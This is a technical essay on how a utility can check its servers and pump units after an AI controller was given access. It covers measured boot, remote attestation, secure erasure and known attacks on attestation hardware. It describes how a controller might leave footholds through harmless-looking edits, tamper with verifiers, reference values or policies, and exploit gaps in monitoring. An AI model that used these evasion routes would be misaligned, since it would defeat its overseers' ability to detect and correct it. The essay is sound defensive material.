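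Suppose the controller gave the tank-level account permission to read the whole sensor database. The engineers can find out which permissions the schedule needs by removing them one at a time on a test copy and checking whether the schedule still works. They also need to replace the account's password, because the controller created it and may have kept it. Even with only the necessary permissions, an intruder using the account could see how full the tanks are, so the utility has to decide whether the better schedule is worth that risk.

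Checking permissions would not expose the change in the next case. Suppose the scheduling software rejects any demand reading above 900 cubic metres an hour as a sensor error. The town has grown, so real demand now exceeds 900 on hot days, and the software has been planning with old readings instead. The controller fixes the fault by deleting the check. Every test against past demand passes, because those records contain no absurd readings. But a broken sensor, or anyone who can send false readings, could now make the software start every pump at once.

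A narrower repair would raise the limit to the most the pipes can carry. To tell the two repairs apart, the utility needs tests that use readings the old software rejected, including impossible ones, and it should write these tests itself. The manifest allows changes to the file that contains the edit, so an engineer who checks only the file's name can't tell which repair was made.

In the hardest case, every edit is reasonable when someone looks at it alone:

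- The software now loads its settings from a shared folder, so that engineers can edit them more easily.
- The mail system saves attachments from suppliers in the same folder.
- The software reloads its settings whenever a file in the folder changes.
- The server keeps its logs for three days instead of ninety, to save disk space.

Together, these edits let a stranger change the pump schedule by email, and the evidence disappears after three days. An engineer who approved them one at a time over six hours might not notice. The utility should review them as a set before committing any of them, and ask who can now affect the pumps but could not before. This question concerns authority, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, rather than permission. Alhindi's path-tracing method would show the route from the mailbox to the pumps.

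A controller that visits often could spread the edits over several months. If the utility takes a new reference state after each visit, it will compare each visit only with the one before. It should keep the oldest reference state and all the manifests, and occasionally review the accumulated changes together. It is less clear whether engineers can find a flaw that a much more capable controller has hidden well.

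### An owner and an expiry date for every permission

Requiring every lasting permission to have a named owner and an expiry date would deal with many leftovers. This works well on forgotten test accounts, because nobody at the utility will agree to own one, and if someone does by mistake, the account closes on its expiry date. The owner has to be a person or a post at the utility, since an AI agent that owned its own permission could renew it indefinitely. A post is better than a named person because people leave.

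The rule helps much less in the other two cases. Deleting the input check created no permission that someone could own or that could expire. The edits to the shared folder did create permissions, but each might have a sensible owner who renews it every year without knowing about the others. Owners can also start renewing permissions out of habit. Zhong and colleagues found that in 80 of their 290 reports, users had let the agent act without asking them, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. The utility could make habitual renewal less likely by keeping the number of permissions small and showing each owner when somebody last used them.

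Expiry can also cause harm. If nobody renews the tank-level account before it closes on 31 March, the schedule loses its readings. *Tracking State Footprints* raises the similar question of how a system can cancel tentative changes after a time without stopping legitimate long-running work.

How the utility should handle a permission's expiry depends on what uses it. Access for testing should simply end. A permission that the pumps rely on needs a warning well before its expiry date and a safe state to fall back on. For the tank-level account, that state is fixed running times. The utility should let the account expire on a test copy before 1 April to check that the fixed times load.

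## Measured boot: recording what a machine loads

To match the scheduling server against the manifest, the utility has to know what software the server is running. It can't rely on the server's operating system to report this, because an altered operating system can show an inspector the original version of a file while running a different one. In measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next piece and sends the hash to a security chip before letting it run, so a changed component's hash is recorded before the component can conceal the change.

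The chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), built to a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. It has 24 registers for these records, and software cannot write to them directly.

### From the first code to the operating system

When a PC is switched on, the processor starts at a fixed point in code that the manufacturer supplied. This code is a root of trust: everyone has to assume that it behaves correctly, because nothing beneath it can check it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) sets out what happens next, up to the point where the operating system takes over:

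1. The first code hashes the rest of the motherboard's firmware, sends the hash to the chip and starts the firmware.
2. The firmware hashes any drivers on plug-in cards and records some of its own settings, such as the order in which it tries the disks.
3. The firmware hashes the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system, and starts it.
4. The bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel and starts it. GRUB, a common Linux bootloader, also records every command it executes and the options it passes to the kernel, according to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*.

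Hashes of the motherboard firmware go into register 0, hashes of its settings into register 1 and hashes of the bootloader into register 4. Registers 8 to 15 are for the operating system.

### The extend rule

The chip changes a register only by "extending" it. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation for a widely used open-source firmware, gives the rule as

new value = *H*(old value ‖ *H*(component)),

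where *H* is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The register starts at zero when the machine resets.

Suppose a server loads firmware *F*, bootloader *B* and kernel *K*, and records all three in one register. The register passes through these values:

- *r*₁ = *H*(0 ‖ *H*(*F*))
- *r*₂ = *H*(*r*₁ ‖ *H*(*B*))
- *r*₃ = *H*(*r*₂ ‖ *H*(*K*))

The utility's reference state contains *r*₃. Suppose the controller has replaced the bootloader with an altered version, *B′*. The firmware is unchanged, so the register still reaches *r*₁. The firmware then hashes *B′* before starting it, and the register becomes *r*₂′ = *H*(*r*₁ ‖ *H*(*B′*)). Loading the unchanged kernel gives *H*(*r*₂′ ‖ *H*(*K*)), which differs from *r*₃.

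Once *B′* is running, it can send the chip any value, because the chip does not check where values come from. To restore the expected result, *B′* would need an *x* for which *H*(*r*₂′ ‖ *x*) equals *r*₃. But *r*₃ is the hash of a different input, which begins with *r*₂, and with a sound 256-bit hash each guess at *x* has about one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of working.

Taking several steps does not help either, because the last step would have to start from *r*₂ and the step before it from *r*₁. The only practical way to reach *r*₁ is to extend a register that holds zero, and the register returns to zero only at a reset, which also sends the processor back to the first code. The Trusted Computing Group therefore forbids resetting the chip without also resetting the machine. If someone can reset the chip separately, the record proves nothing, as Werling, Zahin and Seifert argue in *Not Discrete Enough*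 (2025).

*B′* can still misreport whatever loads after it. For example, it could start an altered kernel and send the chip the genuine kernel's hash. The first mismatch in a chain is therefore good evidence, but the entries after it are not. The Trusted Computing Group warns checkers not to disregard code from a failed start-up attempt, because malicious code could add records that hide the fact that it ran.

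### Replaying the event log

A wrong register value shows that something differs but not what. To identify the difference, the firmware and later software keep an event log with an entry for each hash they send to the chip. *PCR Boot Events*, from strongSwan, prints one Ubuntu machine's full log, which has 136 entries.

The log is an ordinary file that an intruder could edit, so the utility first replays it, starting from zero, applying the extend rule to each logged hash in turn, and comparing the result with the chip's register. If the two match, the log contains the hashes that the chip received, in the right order. The utility then compares each entry with its reference list. In the example, the first entry matches and the second does not, so the bootloader has changed.

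If the controller edited the log to show the hash of the original bootloader, the replay would produce *r*₃, but the chip would hold a different value. The utility would then know that the log was false, but not which entry was wrong.

In practice, the main log can be incomplete. In *TPMSpy* (2026), Lacko and Švenda recorded the traffic between virtual machines and their simulated TPMs, using 14 versions of systemd, the software that starts the other services on most Linux systems. They started each version 1,000 times. The main log matched the traffic from the firmware and bootloader, but some later measurements were in two separate files. Anyone who replayed only the main log would get the wrong values for the affected registers and might suspect tampering. One measurement had been part of systemd since 2016, but its developers did not document it until 2021.

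### Secure boot and sealing

Measured boot records an altered bootloader but doesn't stop it from running. Secure boot is designed to stop it. The firmware checks each component's digital signature and runs only those signed by an approved signer.

A component with a valid signature can still be unsafe. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for an open-source tool that checks these records, describes attackers replacing a bootloader with an older version that has a known flaw. Secure boot accepts the old version because its signature is still valid, and withdrawing the signing key could stop many other machines from starting. Secure boot therefore works best alongside measured boot, which would record the old version's hash so that the utility could compare it with a list of current bootloaders.

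The chip can seal a secret by encrypting it and releasing it only when certain registers hold chosen values, so a wrong measurement in those registers immediately prevents its release. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can seal its disk key this way. According to Werling and colleagues, Windows extends register 11 as soon as it has the key, so that software that starts later cannot get the chip to release the key again.

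The utility could seal the key that the scheduling server uses to send commands to the pumps. A server with an altered bootloader would still start, but it could not command the pumps. This works only if the utility chooses the right registers. BitLocker's default relies on register 7, which records the secure boot settings and the certificate that approved the bootloader, rather than the bootloader's own hash. An old bootloader approved under the same certificate would leave register 7 unchanged. Adding register 4 would catch it, but the utility would then have to reseal the key whenever the bootloader gets an update. Sealing also doesn't protect a key that the controller copied during the visit, while the server was using it.

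### Late launch

Measured boot depends on a long chain of firmware, much of which its makers keep secret. Late launch starts a second, shorter chain on a machine that is already running. A processor instruction resets a separate group of registers, records the hash of a small program in them and hands control to that program.

The Trusted Computing Group calls the starting point of this chain a dynamic root of trust. In principle, trust in the new chain depends on the chip and the late launch mechanism, but not on the bootloader or firmware that ran earlier. The utility could use late launch to run a small inspection program on a server whose bootloader it no longer trusts. However, the group allows designs in which the new chain depends on the earlier one, so the utility would have to find out whether its hardware works this way.

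### Files loaded after start-up

The scheduling program loads after the kernel, so the boot chain does not measure it. On Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which dates from 2004, applies the same method to ordinary files. Before a program or library runs, the kernel hashes the file, adds an entry to a separate log and extends register 10. *TPM-Attest* (2026) describes how IMA begins this log with a value computed from registers 0 to 7, which ties the list of files to that start-up.

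Keylime compares the log with a list of approved hashes. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* suggests a test in which an administrator runs a script that is not on the list. In the sample output, 781 files match and one is unknown, and Keylime marks the machine as failed.

A slightly different command could avoid this alarm. In a message to Linux developers in February 2025, Nicholas Wang of the University of Illinois reported that when someone runs a script by passing it to an interpreter, the program that carries out the script's instructions, IMA records only the interpreter. If the utility wrote its scheduling software in Python and starts it with `python schedule.py`, the log may show an approved copy of Python but not `schedule.py`. IMA can also record every file that programs read, but Wang's group expected this to be too slow and hard to manage.

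Wang also pointed out that IMA normally records an unchanged file only once between restarts. If a program first runs from a folder that Keylime's list ignores, and someone then moves it elsewhere on the same filesystem and runs it again, IMA adds no new entry.

IMA also relies on the kernel that contains it. An intruder who takes over the running kernel can stop IMA from recording, even if the kernel was genuine when it loaded. According to *PDRIMA* (2025), the many extensions of IMA share this weakness.

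The utility should therefore restart the server after the visit, once staff have saved a copy of its memory. A restart makes IMA record every file again. It is also necessary for the boot record, because if the server last started before the visit, its boot registers contain no measurement of a bootloader that the controller replaced on the disk during the visit.

### Recomputing the reference state

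The approved repair changes the scheduling program, so the program needs a new reference hash. Restarting the repaired server and saving everything it records as the new reference would be easy, but it could hide other changes. If the controller had also altered the kernel, the altered kernel's hash would become part of the reference, and every later check would pass.

Taking reference values from a running machine is common. The system in *PRA-TLS* (2026) does this for its boot chain, and Keylime supplies a script for it. The method is reasonable before the visit, when the utility has no particular reason to doubt the server. Afterwards, the utility has to calculate the values from the source code it approved, on a machine that the controller never touched:

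1. The engineers fix the exact version of the source code that they approved in the manifest.
2. The clean machine compiles that version and hashes the result. Keylime recommends doing this kind of work on an encrypted computer that is permanently cut off from the internet.
3. For everything that should not have changed, the utility uses hashes from before the visit or from the supplier. Keylime can build its list from a Linux distributor's package repository. For firmware, the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) defines a file format for expected values.
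4. The utility applies the extend rule to get the new register values. If the approved change replaced kernel *K* with *K*\*, the only new calculation is *H*(*r*₂ ‖ *H*(*K*\*)). A new bootloader would mean recalculating everything from *r*₁ onwards.
5. Staff install the compiled files on the server, reseal its keys to the new values, restart it and compare.

The server should receive the files from the clean machine rather than compile its own. Two builds of the same source often differ in small ways, such as an embedded date, and any difference changes the hash.

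Step 4 works only if the measurements are predictable. The Trusted Computing Group requires firmware to record measurements in the same order at every start-up, and excludes clocks and serial numbers from the registers for settings. According to coreboot's *Measured Boot*, this open-source firmware puts data that changes in a separate register so that people can still calculate the others in advance. Register 10 is less predictable because Linux may load parts of the kernel in a different order each time, so the final value can differ even between machines with identical software. For this register, the utility should replay the log and compare its entries one by one.

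Every hash would also match if the engineers had approved the repair that deleted the check on demand readings, because the clean machine would compile the same repair.

The comparison also has to take place outside the server, using register values that the chip has signed (remote attestation).

### What the record leaves out

Many footholds are not programs. Adding a second login key, for example, changes none of the boot measurements. Keylime's sample IMA rules would not record the key either, because they cover programs, libraries and kernel modules, and skip temporary files, logs and the filesystems that containers commonly use. The same is true of many settings files and timers. The utility has to compare all of these directly with the reference state, preferably by reading the disk from another machine.

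Measured boot also does not fully cover the firmware's own settings. The Trusted Computing Group requires some measurements, only recommends others, and lets manufacturers give owners a way to turn off certain optional ones. Even the record that someone has opened the computer's case is optional.

Gaps like these are hard to notice because an unmeasured component is missing from both the register and the log, so the two still match. Lacko and Švenda found a few by comparing the traffic with systemd's documentation. In one Fedora 43 configuration, the expected measurement of the kernel's options was missing from the traffic. They acknowledge that their method alone cannot detect an unmeasured component.

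Approved firmware can have flaws too. Werling and colleagues give two examples that attackers can exploit early in start-up, before the machine asks for a password: CVE-2025-3052, a flaw in how firmware handles stored settings, and LogoFAIL, a group of flaws in the code that reads image files. An intruder could use such a flaw to run code inside firmware whose hash is on the approved list. The utility can remove versions with known flaws from the list, but this does not help with flaws that only the controller has found.

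Network cards, disks and other devices run their own firmware. Under the 2023 specification, the motherboard's firmware "should" record the firmware of devices that are able to report it, but does not have to. The Trusted Computing Group says this may become mandatory in a later version. Some devices can also accept new firmware while the computer is running, which leaves the record out of date until the next restart. The control units on the utility's pumps are separate computers, so the server's record does not cover them. If the units cannot produce their own records, the utility may have to replace their firmware.

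A more ordinary problem is that harmless updates also change hashes. *PRA-TLS* cites Ruffin and colleagues' 2025 case study of Keylime, in which unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail the checks. *Toward usable open source remote attestation for cloud and edge*, a 2025 talk by Red Hat engineers Sturmann and Peters, also lists system updates among the remaining obstacles to using these checks in practice.

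False alarms like these can teach staff to approve whatever fails. For one kind of set-up, Keylime advises administrators to add the files that failed to the approved list, or exclude them from checking, repeating this until the machine passes. This is sensible on a new machine that they trust, but after a visit it would approve a foothold along with the harmless files. None of these sources measured how often operators accept a bad file this way, so the size of the risk is unknown.

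The utility can reduce false alarms by installing no other updates from the start of the visit until the final comparison is complete. After that, it can add each update's hashes to the reference list before installing the update. Mismatches would then be rare enough for an engineer to investigate each one.

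## Remote attestation: proving the recorded state to someone else

After a restart, the scheduling server's security chip holds a record of what the server loaded. In remote attestation, the chip signs the record and a separate machine checks it.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual names for the parties in remote attestation. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

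| Role | What it does | At the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The scheduling server and its chip |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence under a policy and issues a result | A small computer in a locked room, which the controller could never reach |
| Relying party | Uses the result to decide what to allow | The gateway that passes the server's commands to the pumps |
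| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The clean machine that compiled the approved code |
| Verifier owner | Sets the verifier's policy | The utility's security engineer |

Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar use, in which dangerous equipment, such as a power grid or a chemical plant, accepts commands only from devices that have passed a check.

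### One exchange after the logout

Suppose that by nine in the evening the controller has logged out and staff have rebuilt and restarted the server. The check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier generates a fresh random number *n*, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The server passes *n* to its chip. The chip signs *n* together with its register values, using a private key *K* that should never leave the chip. The result is a quote, *q* = Sign_K(*n*, register values).
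3. The server sends the verifier the quote and the event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature, using the public key that the utility recorded for this server before the visit. It also checks that the quote contains the *n* it has just sent.
5. The verifier replays the log and compares the result with the signed register values.
6. It compares each log entry with the reference state and applies its policy.
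7. If everything matches, it signs a pass that is valid for ten minutes and returns it to the server.
8. The server presents the pass to the gateway. The gateway checks the verifier's signature and the expiry time, then starts accepting pump commands.

A quote from last week would fail at step 4 because it contains a different number. An edited log would fail at step 5. If the bootloader had changed and the log recorded the change correctly, the server would fail at step 6.

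The gateway refuses commands unless it has a valid pass, so a verifier breakdown has the same effect as a failed check. The utility needs to plan for this, for example by having the pumps return to fixed running times.

Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the passport model, because the server carries its result to the gateway as a traveller carries a passport. In their background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the gateway, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result directly from the verifier. This would suit the utility better if the gateway requested new evidence before each schedule change. With a ten-minute pass issued at 9:00, a server compromised at 9:01 could keep sending commands until 9:10.

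### What a pass establishes

A pass establishes that key *K* signed these measurements after the verifier generated *n*. The utility needs other evidence for anything beyond that.

The manufacturer's endorsement can show that *K* belongs to a genuine chip, but not that the chip is in the utility's server. A clean machine of the same model elsewhere could produce an equally good quote, so the utility has to record which key belongs to which server, preferably while someone is standing in front of the machine.

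Even the right key does not show where the next message comes from. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which adds attestation to a standard kind of encrypted connection. An attacker could let a client verify a genuine server and then receive the client's data on a different machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected working systems, including one that Meta built for WhatsApp. The utility's gateway should also check that each command is signed with a new key, created after the visit and sealed in the server's chip.

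Because attestation relies on the server's measurements, passing attestation does not show that approved software is harmless, and it does not cover anything the server never measured.

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but not when the measurements were made. Birkholz and colleagues warn that values may have existed long before the chip signed them. A quote taken before the server restarts would therefore have a fresh signature but describe the old start-up. The server's state could also change immediately after it produces the quote.

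There are two other common ways to date evidence. The attester can add a signed timestamp, but then the verifier has to trust a clock that the controller may have been able to change. A host with thousands of machines can broadcast a new number to all of them at regular intervals, so the verifier doesn't have to track a separate nonce for each. But an attacker who delays these broadcasts can make old evidence look fresh, and Birkholz and colleagues say that protecting the messages against reordering and loss does not prevent this. For a single server at the end of a visit, a nonce from the verifier is the better choice.

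### Code that removes itself before the check

Suppose the utility checks one of its pump control units at noon and again at six. If the controller replaces the unit's program at three and restores the original at five, both checks pass. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) studies this gap on small embedded devices, which have only a few kilobytes of memory. TOCTOU stands for "time of check, time of use".

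Malicious code on the device can evade even a surprise check. The request has to reach the device over a network, so the code can erase itself when it detects the request.

Very frequent checks would work in principle, but they take up too much of the processor's time. To catch all temporary code, the device would have to leave less time between checks than the fastest such code needs to arrive, act and disappear. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon suppose that this takes a million processor cycles. Checking 4 kilobytes of program memory takes about 3.6 million cycles, or roughly half a second on a typical device. The share of time left for the device's real work would then be below

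10⁶ / (10⁶ + 3.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 22%.

Code that only has to switch something on might need far fewer than a million cycles, which would leave even less.

Their solution, RATA, adds a small hardware circuit that watches for any write to program memory. The circuit keeps a record of the latest modification in a place that no software can alter, and every attestation includes this record. One version stores the time from a secure clock. Few small devices have such a clock, so the other version stores one of the verifier's own challenges, which have the same function as the nonce. For the pump unit, it would work like this:

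1. At noon, the verifier sends challenge *c*₁. The unit's program matches the reference, and its modification record contains an older challenge, *c*₀, from the first check after the utility last updated the unit.
2. At three, the controller replaces the program, and the circuit detects the write. Restoring the original at five is another write.
3. At six, the verifier sends *c*₂. The program memory has changed since the last check, so the circuit replaces *c*₀ with *c*₂ in the record.
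4. The program matches the reference again, but the record now contains *c*₂. The verifier can conclude that something modified the program after the noon check.

If nobody had changed the program, the record would still contain *c*₀. The unit must accept challenges only from the verifier, because otherwise the controller could send *c*₀ again and restore the old record.

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon proved the method secure under a formal definition, and used a model checker to verify that their circuit follows the rules the proof requires. The method also made most checks faster, because a verifier that already knows the program needs to check only the short modification record. On a device with 8 kilobytes of program memory, this took about 50 milliseconds instead of a second, according to De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software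 Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices*.

RATA shows that a change took place but not what the temporary program did. The utility would still have to find out whether the pump had run at the wrong time or the unit had sent anything over the network. RATA also updates the record whenever the device restarts, so a power cut looks the same as a modification. It does not cover changes to data or tampering with the hardware. It also needs a new circuit, so the utility could not add it to its existing pump units by installing software.

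### Keeping a history, or preventing changes

The scheduling server is too complex for RATA, but its chip already keeps some history, which lasts until the next restart. If Linux measured a temporary program when it ran at three o'clock, the program's hash will still be in the log at six, even if the controller has deleted the file. The log will not include every such program, because Linux does not record everything that runs.

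The utility should therefore take a quote and a copy of the log at noon, and again after the controller's access ends but before anyone restarts the server. Entries that appear only in the later log show what ran for the first time during the visit. If the later log does not begin with the noon entries, the server restarted in between and part of the history is missing. The quote taken after the final restart instead shows what the server loads now.

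Another approach is to prevent changes between checks. *CASU* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit that blocks writes to a small device's approved program and prevents any other code from running. If something tries either, the device resets. Only an update carrying proof of the verifier's approval can change the program. After a successful update, the verifier knows that the program will stay the same until the next one, so it does not have to keep checking. The verifier can resend the latest update to find out whether the device is still working.

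With CASU in the pump units, the controller could not change their programs unless it obtained the key used to approve updates. If a repair required new pump software, the utility itself would review and approve it. Like RATA, CASU does not protect against physical attacks.

An unchanged program can still misbehave if an attacker exploits a flaw in it. The 2024 overview describes stronger kinds of evidence for small devices:

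- **Proof of execution** shows that a particular piece of code ran from start to finish and produced a particular output. The utility could use this to check that a tank-level reading came from the approved measuring code.
- **Control-flow attestation** also records the order in which the program ran its instructions, which exposes attacks that make approved code run in the wrong order.
- **Data-flow attestation** adds a record of the program's inputs, so that the verifier can repeat the calculation and detect data that an attacker has corrupted.

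Each step requires more hardware or running time. Somebody also has to work out which sequences of instructions are legitimate for each program, so that the verifier can check against them.

### Keeping the verifier outside the grant

All of this assumes that the controller could not influence the check. If it had administrator rights across the utility's network, it may have had several ways to do so:

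- It could have enrolled the key of another, clean machine under the scheduling server's name. The verifier would then receive perfect quotes from the wrong machine.
- It could have added the hash of an altered bootloader to the reference values.
- It could have changed the policy so that the verifier ignores a certain folder or register.
- It could have altered the verifier's program, or copied the key with which the verifier signs its passes.
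- It could have added a key of its own to the gateway's list of trusted verifiers.

Birkholz and colleagues say that the process loses its integrity if an attacker can change the policies, endorsements or reference values. The reason is easy to see with a little probability. A pass is evidence that the server is clean only if

P(pass | clean) > P(pass | foothold).

A pass is stronger evidence that the server is clean the more times likelier a clean server is to pass than a compromised one. If the controller can add its own bootloader to the reference values, it can make both certain to pass, and a pass then gives the utility no reason to believe that the server is clean. The same is true if the controller has control of the keys, the policy or the verifier's program, because any one of these is enough to produce a pass.

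The grant must therefore give the controller no power to change anything that determines the result of the check on its own work. This includes indirect authority as well as direct permissions. If the verifier downloads its policy from a file server that the controller administers, the controller can change the policy without logging in to the verifier. For the same reason, the grant must exclude the machine that compiles the reference software and the accounts of the engineers who run it.

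The controller should preferably not be able to read the policy either. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping policies and reference values confidential, because they can help an attacker understand the defences. For example, a hostile controller that could see which folders the verifier ignores would know where to hide a file. The utility should not depend on this secrecy, though, because much attestation software is public and the controller may be able to guess the rest.

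If the verifier itself needs repair, the utility can let the controller work on it, but then needs a second verifier to check the first. Birkholz and colleagues allow a relying party to require proof of a verifier's own state before accepting its results. The chain of verifiers has to end at a machine that the utility trusts for some other reason, such as a new computer that has never been on the controller's network.

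If the utility discovers after the visit that the controller could reach the verifier, it can no longer rely on a pass from that verifier. Staff should rebuild the verifier, restore the policy and the old reference values from copies made before noon, and re-enrol each server's key by connecting directly to the machine. They also have to give the verifier a new signing key and remove the old key from the gateway, since the controller may have a copy of it.

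### Attacks on attestation hardware

The utility's cloud jobs run on someone else's hardware. Some Intel and AMD processors offer protection for such jobs, called confidential computing. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that may share a physical server with others) so that even the server's owner should not be able to read it. The processor also signs reports of the software the virtual machine started with. Researchers broke these protections several times in 2025 and 2026.

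Most of the attacks require someone to attach a device to the server's memory. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating-system kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). One attack, Battering RAM, used a module costing less than 50 euros (KU Leuven). In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 and used it to extract the keys for signing reports from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report on any computer. A fresh nonce does not prevent this, because the attacker can sign the nonce too.

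*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an attack that uses a device made from about $159 worth of parts. The attacker must control the server's software and spend a few minutes installing the device, but can carry out the rest of the attack without returning to the server. On Intel's system, the attacker can start a virtual machine that contains a backdoor and get the processor to sign a report describing a trusted one.

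The makers consider physical attacks outside the protection these products promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix. Chuang and colleagues accept that the products were meant for data centres whose operators keep the machines physically secure, but object that many customers use them precisely to avoid trusting the operator. They report that Intel has indicated it cannot correct the memory encryption in current processors with an update. They suggest that customers verify where a machine is, or accept reports only from listed processors in secure places.

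The Mior attack, which became public in November 2026, is different because AMD's protection was supposed to withstand it. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own account, describes a software-only attack that can forge valid reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attacker must control both the server's firmware and its hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. The server must also contain a suitable device, such as a graphics card. The team tested one recent processor and thinks two older generations may be affected. AMD has listed a firmware fix dated 12 August and planned to send server makers a further update in December, which customers must then get from those makers.

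An invited controller with an ordinary account inside a virtual machine has none of the access that these attacks require. If it administers the physical server, including the hypervisor and firmware, it may be able to forge reports through Mior without anyone touching the hardware. The utility should not give the controller those rights, and should ask its cloud provider whether the fixes are in place.

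A controller that can get a device installed has more options. It doesn't need a robot, since a technician might install the device thinking it is a routine part. The utility should allow no unplanned hardware work on its servers during the visit, and should have someone who did not take instructions from the controller look inside any machine that was opened. The scheduling server's chip uses a different technology, so these attacks do not apply to it, but a person with access to the machine may be able to interfere with the chip in other ways.

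Physical access matters most when the company that runs the controller offers an attestation from its own servers, because its staff can open those servers at any time. The utility then has to trust the company's control over who can reach the machines, as well as the signature on the report.

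## Erasing and rebuilding instead of inspecting

If the utility doubts that its checks would find every foothold on the scheduling server, it can erase the server and rebuild it from copies that the controller never touched. Someone who searches a used server has to recognise changes that somebody else chose and may have hidden. Comparing a server with a known copy is easier because the inspector only has to find differences, without knowing what a foothold looks like. Erasing the server also removes the harmless differences that build up in use, so a mismatch after the rebuild is worth investigating.

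The erasure is hard to confirm. If the server's own software does the erasing, altered firmware could keep a copy of itself and still report success.

### Proofs of secure erasure

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes how a small device can prove that it has erased its memory, even if it is running hostile software. A verifier sends the device enough random data to fill all its writable memory, and the device sends the same data back. The device can return all the data correctly only if it has overwritten everything else in that memory.

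Suppose one of the pump control units has 1,000 bytes of writable memory and the controller left a 20-byte foothold there. The verifier sends 1,000 random bytes and then asks for them back. The unit can store only 980 of them without overwriting the foothold, so it has to guess the other 20. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the chance of guessing all 20 is one in 256²⁰, or about one in 10⁴⁸. A one-byte foothold would pass a single test one time in 256, but would pass four tests in a row only about one time in four billion. The data has to be random because a foothold could pass a test that used only zeros without storing any of them.

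Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also give a version in which the device replies with only a message authentication code, which is like a hash that also depends on a key. The key is the last part of the random data, so the device has to keep everything until the end. With an ordinary hash, it could process each piece as it arrived and then discard it. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and computing the fastest of three codes took another 28. The verifier can also use the encrypted new program as the random data, then release the decryption key once the device has passed.

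The proof needs several assumptions:

- The verifier knows how much memory the device has. A foothold could wait out the test on a forgotten memory card.
- Nobody has altered the hardware, and the short program that runs the test is in memory that software cannot change.
- The device gets no outside help. Otherwise it could pass the random data to another computer, which would work out the reply.

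The utility could meet the last condition by unplugging the unit from the network and connecting it only to the verifier. For wireless devices, Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the radio.

They also describe a shortcut that would be risky here. The verifier checks only some blocks of memory, chosen at random. If a fraction *f* of the blocks contains malicious code and the verifier checks *t* of them, the chance of detection is

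1 − (1 − *f*)^*t*.

In their example, the memory has 5,120 blocks of 128 bytes, 1% of them are bad, and the verifier checks 512. The formula gives about a 99.4% chance of detection (the paper prints 99.94%). But a foothold can be much smaller than 1% of memory. If it fits in one block, the same check finds it only about one time in ten.

Later protocols allow for a device that can contact an outside helper. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and times each answer. If the helper is far enough away, its answers arrive too late.

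This tolerance has drawbacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three small devices. The three protocols from Bursuc and colleagues took between 7 and 31 seconds to erase 2 to 8 kilobytes. At the chosen settings, they guarantee that the device erased 90% of that area, with at most one chance in a thousand that a cheating device passes. The remaining tenth of 8 kilobytes is about 800 bytes, more than enough to hold a login key. Guaranteeing 99% would take hundreds of timed questions. For a pump unit that staff can unplug, the simpler protocol is the better choice.

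### A clean start for a whole computer

The scheduling server is harder to clear than a pump unit because its network card, disks and other parts have their own processors and memory. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) presents a method meant to show that such a machine contains exactly the content its owner chose. The method uses no secret keys or security chips and assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power. It needs a trusted device attached to the machine, a source of true random numbers and an accurate specification of the hardware.

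The trusted device, which acts as the verifier, first tells each part of the machine to load the chosen content. It then sends each part random numbers that define a polynomial to compute over its memory:

*H*(*v*) = Σ (*v*ᵢ ⊕ *s*ᵢ) *x*ⁱ mod *p*.

Here *v*ᵢ is the *i*-th piece of memory, *s*ᵢ is a number derived from the random values, ⊕ combines the two bit by bit, *x* is another random number and *p* is a large prime. The fastest way to compute this is Horner's rule, which rewrites 3 + 2*x* + 5*x*² as 3 + *x*(2 + 5*x*) so that each term needs one multiplication and one addition. Gligor and Woo proved that, in their detailed model of a computer, no other program can match Horner's rule in both time and memory. An extra instruction would therefore make the answer late or take up space that the calculation needs.

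All the parts have to calculate at the same time and finish almost together. Otherwise a network card waiting for its turn could help an infected main processor pass the check, or reinfect the processor after it had passed. Once every answer is correct and on time, and a second check has covered the few bits that the polynomial misses, the verifier loads into memory a trusted program that overwrites the disks.

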